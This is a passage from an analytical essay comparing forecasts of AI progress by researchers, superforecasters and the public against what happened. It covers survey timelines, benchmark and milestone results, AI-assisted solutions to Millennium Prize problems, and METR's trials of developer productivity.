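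After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades. In 1977 John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow commercial jobs. Kurzweil later described researchers' caution about human-level AI as a habit of scientific training, but it was also partly a response to the failure of earlier forecasts.

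### Experts and non-experts

In a 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala compared experts' predictions of human-level AI with other people's and concluded that the two sets were indistinguishable, which would suggest that expertise adds nothing. Grace later discovered that they had misread a column in the spreadsheet used for the comparison. They thought it showed who was an expert, but it recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

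The finding still circulates. BreezyScroll, reporting on a recent survey of AI researchers, cited 2012 research as showing that experts had predicted AI no more accurately than the public. Even a correct comparison could not have shown this in 2012, because many of the predicted dates were still in the future.

### Three surveys and two questions

The AI Impacts surveys are a better source because Grace's team put nearly identical questions several times to a defined population, researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation went to about 20,000 people and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The team also paid respondents, to avoid hearing only from those with strong views.

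The surveys asked when machines could do everything that people do, in two ways. The HLMI question concerned every task, and the question about full automation of labour concerned every occupation. In both cases, respondents were to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. These are the years by which respondents as a group gave an even chance:

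| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the dates researchers gave for the two are 69 to 104 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people. The gap is several times larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved after the release of ChatGPT. Alexander's explanation, in his Asterisk essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, is that many respondents had never thought about the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot. Some had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms for assembling cars.

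This makes it hard to say whether the researchers were pessimists. If machines become able to do every job in 2080, the 2023 respondents will have been 33 years too early on one question and 36 years too late on the other. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the 2023 answers to both questions and recommends reporting a range instead of a single year. The combined forecast gives a 20 percent chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

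AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and summarised the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### How three answers become one year

Dates such as 2061 were calculated from the survey answers. Half of the respondents received probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and supplied a year for each. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability rises with time. They then averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

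Suppose three people each think a milestone has a constant chance of arriving in any given year, and they expect an even chance of it arriving within 5, 10 and 100 years respectively. After 13 years, their probabilities are about 84, 59 and 9 percent. These average roughly 50 percent, so the group's date is 13 years away, although the middle respondent said 10 and the mean of the three answers is about 38.

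This is also why reports of the same survey give different dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives a median individual answer of 100 years, or 2116, for full automation of labour, while the averaged curve reaches 50 percent in 2136. For HLMI, the median individual answer is 2056, and the averaged curve reaches 50 percent in 2061. Dates more than fifty years away also depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, because half the respondents gave no probabilities for years that distant.

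A single milestone arriving before or after its median date doesn't show that the forecast was bad. If the probabilities are sound, about half the milestones on a long list should arrive before their median dates. The 32 milestones here provide fewer than 32 independent tests, because one advance in language models can achieve several of them at once.

### The milestones

Respondents also forecast when AI would reach specific milestones, and many of these dates have now passed. In 2023 Alexander compared the 2016 forecasts for 32 milestones with events and judged the forecasts "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median date and six were late. Only one, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, had not happened by the date by which respondents were 90 percent sure it would.

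The table updates part of his list with later results. The dates are the medians he reports for each survey.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
| Sort much longer lists than any seen in training | 2021 | 2027 | Met in 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Met by 2023 |
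| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Met by 2026 for widely used languages |
| Transcribe varied accents as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | Met in 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | Met in 2022 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | Met in 2021, but disputed |
| Match the top entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Met in 2025 |
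| Prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Met in 2026 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Unmet in 2023, but disputed |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021 | 2027 | Unmet at the end of 2025 |

The 2016 respondents were too optimistic about some of the milestones they expected soonest and too pessimistic about some they expected later. Of the 32 milestones, they expected eight within about five and a half years. None of those came early, and four were still unmet in 2023. They expected fifteen in ten years, and AI systems achieved six of these by 2022, four or five years ahead of the forecast. They placed four milestones 20 to 50 years away, and the two about mathematics arrived 26 and 40 years early.

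Kurzweil's third claim, that people expect too much soon and too little later, predicts this pattern. But a milestone forecast in 2016 for 2066 cannot be overdue in 2026, so the only errors we can see so far among the longest forecasts are pessimistic ones. The overdue milestones also mostly involve playing games and handling objects, while those that came early mostly involve language, programming and mathematics.

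The ten-year forecasts are a fairer test because they have just come due. If the probabilities were sound, seven or eight of the fifteen milestones should have arrived by the end of 2026. Synthetic voices can now read a passage aloud like a human, well enough to fool most listeners, and adding that milestone to the six from 2022 makes seven. By that count the forecasts were about right as a group, though several milestones came much earlier than expected.

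### Mathematics came early

The Putnam is an annual contest for university students in North America, with twelve problems worth ten points each. In 2016 the surveyed researchers gave AI an even chance of matching the top entrants within 35 years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. AI reached the milestone in nine years, about a quarter of the predicted time. By 2022 researchers had moved their forecast to 2027, which was two years too late.

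AI researchers' forecasts were much worse for research mathematics. In 2016 they thought AI was 50 years from proving theorems worthy of top journals. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

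Ignoring acceleration can hardly explain an error this large. If the researchers had judged the amount of work correctly and their only mistake was to assume a constant pace, the pace would have had to double every three or four months to fit thirty years' work into 21 months. They probably overestimated the work as well. Muehlhauser's explanation of Wilbur Wright's mistake fits better. On that account, the researchers saw no way for AI to reach the missing ideas and took this as a sign that those ideas were decades away. But they may not have been immersed in the problem, since they were chosen for their work on machine learning and few would have been research mathematicians.

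### Laundry came late

In 2016 the same population expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a person within about five and a half years, which meant 2021 or early 2022. In 2022 the median forecast was 2027, again about five years away. Companies including Physical Intelligence and Figure showed robots folding ordinary clothes in 2024 and 2025, but the robots were slower than a practised shop worker. A robot that reached the standard in 2026 would still be at least four years late.

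Folding clothes is difficult because cloth changes shape whenever the robot touches it, and the robot must find the edges and corners of a garment it has never seen. Developers could train language models on text that people had already written, but they had no comparable store of recorded hand movements. This fits Kurzweil's view, since he limits his claim of exponential growth to information processing. But specialists were too hopeful about this milestone, which doesn't fit a general pessimism among them.

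The unchanged distance to the goal suggests that respondents were going by a feeling for how hard the task was rather than calculating a date. Alexander compares this with Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about thirty years away. Across the 32 milestones, the typical forecast moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, halfway between keeping the original date and staying the same number of years away. In 2019, however, Zhang and colleagues had found earlier dates for many milestones than the 2016 survey.

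The habit caused little error in 2016, when tasks that sounded moderately hard were five to ten years away. In 2022 some were only months away. The survey closed in August, and by Alexander's account ChatGPT, released that November, met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years ahead. This is the strongest evidence in the surveys that researchers were too pessimistic. But the errors were in forecasts for the next few years, a period over which Kurzweil expects people to be too optimistic.

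Respondents were also poor at judging which tasks AI would do first. Alexander puts the correlation between the order they expected in 2022 and the actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Angry Birds was the milestone they expected soonest, and AI still hadn't met it when he wrote.

### When a milestone counts as met

Whether some of the forecasts count as errors depends on how strictly one reads the question. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft players in matches in December 2018 and reached the top rank of the game's public league in 2019. But the survey asked for a system that plays from a video of the screen, and AlphaStar received much of its information directly from the game's software. Someone who considers strategy the hard part would say the researchers were roughly right to predict 2020, while someone who insists on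 the video requirement would say the milestone is years late.

The Atari milestone can likewise change from late to early. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to outplay professional game testers on all Atari games by 2026, and Alexander marked this as unmet in 2023. DeepMind's Agent57 had beaten the standard human scores on a set of 57 games in 2020. There are hundreds of Atari games, so Agent57 didn't meet the milestone as written, but marking it unmet greatly understates what Agent57 did. Counting the milestone as met would raise the number of ten-year forecasts met on time from seven to eight.

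Whether some other milestones have been met depends on who is judging. Three judges accepted that ChatGPT could explain an AI's choice of moves in a computer game, but a convincing explanation may have nothing to do with how the game-playing program chose them. The milestone for new theorems requires the AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, so solving a famous problem is not enough. A strict judge might therefore date that milestone later, but this is unlikely to make a forecast of 2066 accurate.

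The best-known dispute is over when AI could first write simple algorithms in the programming language Python, such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. Alexander dates this milestone to 2021, while the 2022 respondents gave a median of 2025. He concludes that they had failed to notice that AI could already do this, and people sometimes repeat his conclusion as proof that AI researchers didn't know what existing systems could do.

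Programming assistants could write quicksort by 2022. But Grace and colleagues label the item "Simple Python code given spec and examples", which suggests the harder task of working out the program from a description of the goal and some sample lists. It is unclear whether an assistant trained on thousands of copies of quicksort had done that. However, the survey called a task feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year, and a lab with the programming models of 2022 probably could have. The researchers' date of 2025 therefore looks too late even on the harder reading.

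The method of calculation may also account for part of the delay. Respondents given fixed periods usually estimated probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so they could not answer "already done". If someone gave a 90 percent chance within ten years and the fitted curve assumed a constant chance each year, it would reach 50 percent after three years, in 2025. Alexander thought that listing tasks already achieved might have confused people, so he gave more weight to the five milestones ChatGPT met after the survey closed. Those five show that researchers underestimated coming progress, but the Python answer is weak evidence that they did not know what AI could already do.

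## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI

The dispute over quicksort arose because people could read one survey question in several ways. Forecasting tournament organisers try to prevent such disputes by stating beforehand when they will settle each question and what evidence they will use. They then score every forecast, including those that would otherwise be forgotten.

A scoring rule also gives people a reason to report what they believe. For yes-or-no questions, organisers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a person's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.81.

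If someone believes the probability is q but reports p, their expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Their report affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q. So a researcher who privately gives an AI system a 40 percent chance of passing a test, but says 10 percent to seem cautious, adds 0.09 to their expected penalty.

Scoring helps separate the two causes of pessimism that Kurzweil did not distinguish in 2005. It should remove much of the professional caution, so any pessimism that remains probably comes from failing to foresee progress. However, Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can tempt people to report more extreme forecasts than they believe.

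Organisers can also ask specialists and generalists the same questions in the same months, which a test of Kurzweil's second claim requires. The generalists are usually superforecasters, most of whom earned the title by forecasting world politics. They differ somewhat from the observers Kurzweil had in mind, because people can forecast elections and wars well without tracking the growth of computing.

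The main weakness of tournaments is their short range. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to long-run dangers because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies are hard to find. Most AI forecasts scored so far were for one to three years ahead, a period over which Kurzweil expects people to be too optimistic.

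### An early miss on mathematics

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Each benchmark carried a $5,000 prize pool.

One of the four benchmarks was MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems on which the best system scored 6.9 percent in 2021. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3 percent, roughly the level they had forecast for 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, they expected 57 percent and AI scored 68. AI also improved somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly at classifying images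 altered to fool it.

Steinhardt reviewed the results in July 2022 and concluded that the median machine learning researcher would probably have done even worse than the forecasters. He thought so because the MATH forecasts had seemed bold to him when he first saw them, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had also told his group that the MATH benchmark was pointless because AI was so far from solving it. If Steinhardt was right, specialists were more pessimistic than professional forecasters, as Kurzweil would expect. But the researchers had not registered any forecasts, so Steinhardt's conclusion is an informed guess.

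Bad luck explains part of the miss. The 50.3 percent result came out on the day the question closed, and the answer would have been much lower had it closed a day earlier. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could give. However, Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a separate group of experienced forecasters, for a forecast without that limit. They had given only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50 percent in 2026.

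MATH was new in 2021 and few teams had tried it, so forecasters had little past progress to extrapolate from, but the history of other benchmarks would have given them good reason to allow for a jump. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7 to 49 percent within a year of the benchmark's publication.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, compared specialists and generalists directly. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 forecasting questions and tried to change one another's minds. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the results for the 38 questions that the institute could score by mid-2025.

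AI progressed faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
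| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Most of the tournament took place after the MATH score had jumped to 50.3 percent, but participants still underestimated progress despite this recent warning.

If the four outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would imply about a one in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about one in 32,000. But the outcomes, like the survey milestones, weren't independent. However closely they were linked, the chance of all four could be no higher than the lowest figure in each column, which is about one in 12 for the experts and one in 43 for the superforecasters.

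On these questions the specialists were less pessimistic than the generalists, the reverse of Kurzweil's second claim. But the experts may not have been typical of their field, because people who join a tournament about threats to humanity's survival probably take rapid AI progress more seriously than the average machine learning researcher does.

The climate questions suggest that the experts' better AI forecasts owed something to optimism as well as to knowledge. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts expected more than the superforecasters:

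| Measure in 2024 | Experts | Superforecasters | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, tonnes a year | 600,000 | 320,000 | 10,000 |

The experts forecast sixty times as much carbon capture as took place. If their advantage over the superforecasters had been greater knowledge, they should have been closer to the truth on both AI and climate. General optimism about their own field would make them better forecasters where progress is fast and worse where it is slow, which is what happened. It would also fit Tichy's Austrian survey, in which the people who rated themselves most expert were the most optimistic. Two climate questions and four AI questions are a small sample, but neither set contains any sign that closeness to a field made people pessimistic about it.

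Earlier studies of solar and wind power found the opposite result, with experts underestimating how fast costs would fall. Manufacturers were already mass-producing solar panels and wind turbines when those experts made their forecasts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air were still rare in 2022, and their growth depended on projects that companies had announced but not built, so forecasts about them were open to the planning fallacy.

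### Simple rules against human judgement

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Among them, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Specialist knowledge and general forecasting skill therefore both seem to improve accuracy, by roughly the same amount.

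Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

Trend extrapolation did well, which Kurzweil could take as further support for his advice, but so did the no-change rule, which assumes no progress at all. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen, such as the use of a dangerous weapon, or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change is safe on such questions, but on the AI questions it would have kept the MATH score at its 2022 level and ruled out an olympiad gold medal. The overall result is therefore little evidence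 of how the two rules compare in a fast-growing field.

The tournament also can't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about dangers by 2100. The next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9 percent and the superforecasters at 1 percent.

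### Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected rapid progress

A later survey suggests that not everyone close to AI is pessimistic about benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, invited readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, analysed the 421 responses.

Nearly three-quarters of the respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040, far earlier than the researchers in Grace and colleagues' surveys. The respondents had found the survey mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, so the selection effect was strong.

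| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
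| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for research problems and hard mathematics were almost exactly right. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they expected them to rise quickly along the steep part of an S-curve to near the maximum. Participants in the 2022 tournament had underestimated progress on all their AI benchmarks. Forecasters may have learned from those surprises, or the newer survey may have reached more optimistic people.

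Forecasters made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, and some of their reasons resemble what Kurzweil describes. Epoch AI found that some forecasters wrote about how hard the problems were instead of extending the benchmark's past trend. Others thought, for reasons unrelated to technical progress, that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these might attract scrutiny.

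The most striking error was in revenue. Part of it came from the survey itself, which used a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By the end of that year, the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the higher starting figure. Actual revenue grew 4.8-fold. Even a group that expected human-level machines within a few years underestimated how quickly spending on existing ones would grow. The same people overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three, so they weren't consistently too cautious about AI's effects on society.

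Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. One year of benchmark scores can't settle a disagreement about what will happen over decades, especially since some people who expect HLMI later also expect high scores but doubt that the scores mean much.

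### Biologists and the risk from AI

Specialists in the fields where AI is applied can also misjudge it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters about "uplift", the extra help AI would give a person in creating a biological threat. According to Epoch AI, both groups drastically underestimated the uplift.

The AI Digest respondents made a similar mistake. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Under OpenAI's rules, a model qualified for the higher rating if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued, probably correctly, that AI was unlikely to invent a new threat, but they underweighted the help it could offer a beginner.

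OpenAI decides its own ratings, so the change is weaker evidence than a score on a fixed test. Biologists' immersion in their subject might have made the practical obstacles seem larger. But superforecasters, who don't work in laboratories, made the same error, so immersion can't be the whole explanation.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The professional groups in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave similar forecasts, and some of the panel's numbers can already be checked. In its first survey, in mid-2025, the median expert expected AI to reach 75 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50 percent. The best score Epoch AI had measured was 19 percent in April 2025 and 40.7 percent by December. In about eight months, AI had covered nearly two-fifths of the distance to the experts' figure and 70 percent of the distance to the public's.

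The panel did worse on programming. In late 2025 its members forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

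The experts' forecast was off by five years, but the test had only 15 problems, so solving one or two more can raise a model's score sharply. GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved just one each, though they had solved three different problems between them. The experts had forecast a score of 14 percent, or about two problems, which was three too few and still much too pessimistic.

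In spring 2026 the panel forecast AI's time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a given rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

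The experts' median therefore implied only 18 more minutes of growth in nearly eight months. Murphy and colleagues had judged that the horizon was probably growing four- to tenfold each year. At those rates it would reach about 7.5 to 14 hours by the end of December. The question is about the longest horizon reached by then, so a weaker later model can't lower the answer, and the experts' median is almost certain to be too low.

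For later years, the experts forecast slower progress than the linear growth that Kurzweil would say they had mistakenly assumed. They gave an even chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. If it grew by the same number of minutes each month as they expected for the rest of 2026, it would reach eight hours in September 2028. The median expert seems to have expected progress to slow down, perhaps because of limits on data, energy or reliability, which many panel members had mentioned in earlier surveys. Medians from two questions don't necessarily describe any one person's view, but the experts don't seem to have simply failed to notice acceleration.

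Superforecasters expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028 and the public in 2037. The specialists were therefore more pessimistic than the superforecasters, although they had been less pessimistic in 2022. They were also more pessimistic about AGI, which the panel defined as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. Both groups thought there was an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree it existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. After allowing for the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' forecast implies a 50 percent chance by about 2057.

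In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered again nine months later, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The experts started with higher expectations, but the superforecasters raised theirs more as evidence accumulated. Comparing the two groups may therefore lead to opposite conclusions in different years.

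### Two Millennium Prize problems

The panel's largest error so far concerns mathematics. In the summer of 2025 it asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the six open Millennium Prize problems. The experts' median probabilities turn out to be close to what one would calculate from history alone. Mathematicians had solved one of the original seven problems in 25 years. If solutions continue to arrive at random at that average rate, these are the chances of at least one more:

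| By the end of | Experts' median | Chance at the historical rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 20% | 20% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% |

The historical rate includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI. The experts' first two figures follow from that rate only if one assumes that AI would help with the next solution but wouldn't make it come any sooner. Only the 2040 figure implies much acceleration. We don't know whether anyone made this calculation, though many of the more pessimistic panel members cited the record of one solution in 25 years. Here the outside view, which usually corrects excessive optimism, made people too pessimistic.

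AI solved two of the problems within eleven weeks, starting with the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's agents found a case in which the equations break down, a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches (Smithsonian Magazine, *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*). According to OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents reached the solution on 5 September 2026, about 88 hours after the first agent started. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 10,000 and the cost at $10 million or more.

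The second was the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used in 2012 as an example of a goal whose date nobody can predict. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's Claude model. He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof also implies the Lindelöf hypothesis, a weaker conjecture that had itself seemed far from proof in 2012, which made the Riemann hypothesis look remote.

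Alpöge says he led the work to a promising analogy with a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. This collaboration fits the panel's wording, which counts substantial assistance as well as independent solutions.

Other forecasters were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, pointed to about 2035 just before the announcement and to the 2040s as recently as July. He adds that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) set a harder test, requiring an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its median forecast in June 2026 was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered.

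The panel members' written reasons show what they had overlooked. Optimists cited AI's gold-medal performance at the mathematics olympiad and a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems. Pessimists replied that olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career and needs deep new concepts. Several thought AI would first need an entirely new design. One expert in the field wrote that existing AI could produce new results, but only ones that leading mathematicians would find very easy.

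These objections came from people who understood how hard the problems were. One panel member quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute as saying in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to these problems. The error looks like Wilbur Wright's, but the panel's superforecasters and members of the public gave much the same probabilities as its experts. Being close to the problem may have given the pessimists better arguments without making their forecasts worse than other people's.

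As on the panel's other questions, members within each group disagreed far more than the groups did. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50 percent chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10 percent or less. The people with the best general forecasting records had no advantage either. Murphy and colleagues knew how accurate some members of the public had been in other studies, and the less accurate ones tended to expect faster progress on the Millennium problems, a weak tendency that favoured them on this question.

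Surprise can also lead forecasters to overestimate how soon problems will be solved. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the implied chance on a betting market that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from about 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz thought the old figure was too low but the jump was an overreaction.

The panel's question may still have a different official answer. Its rules require a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution, and a majority of five specialist mathematicians must agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without the AI. The institute called the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of its challenges in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says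 Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute said that a computer's check doesn't satisfy the prize rules, because mathematicians must understand the proof and broadly accept it.

Several panel members gave low forecasts partly because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But the panel's question requires only a report of a solution, not an award. If the institute reports a solution before the end of 2027 and the five mathematicians agree, a forecast of 10 percent will score 0.81. If the institute waits until 2028, the same forecast will score 0.01, and the panel's pessimists will have been right about 2027.

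## Engineers and laboratory leaders forecasting their own work

The panel's experts were mostly forecasting systems that other people build. Engineers and company leaders also forecast their own work, usually over months or a few years. They know the tools and projects firsthand, but Kurzweil expects people to be too hopeful over such short periods.

### Programmers and their AI tools

METR, the nonprofit that developed the time-horizon measure, tested programmers' forecasts in a randomised trial. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years.

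Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which were then among the strongest available.

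The researchers also asked 54 machine learning experts and 34 economics experts to predict the result, and paid them more for closer predictions. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the estimates and the result were:

| Estimate | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 minutes |
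| Developers' belief after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but it added 19 percent. After the study, they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. They could tell long jobs from short ones fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, so their error was specifically about AI.

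This error is hard to notice because a developer does each job only once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to think it was also faster.

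The people closest to the work expected the least from AI, and their forecasts were the least wrong. Kurzweil would predict their caution, but more caution would have made the forecasts more accurate. The machine learning experts and the economists gave almost the same answer, so specialist knowledge of AI made no difference.

The developers' optimism is weak evidence on whether engineers underestimate their field. They were forecasting jobs of about two hours with software they already had, so they had no future growth to overlook. Their error resembles the planning fallacy. Kurzweil's claim concerns only long-range forecasts, and a programmer who overrates this year's tool can still underrate the tools available in five years. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

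### METR's second experiment

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones used newer AI tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the original developers' time by 18 percent and the new developers' time by 4 percent. The uncertainty ranges were 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the first group, and 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the second, so AI may have had no effect on either.

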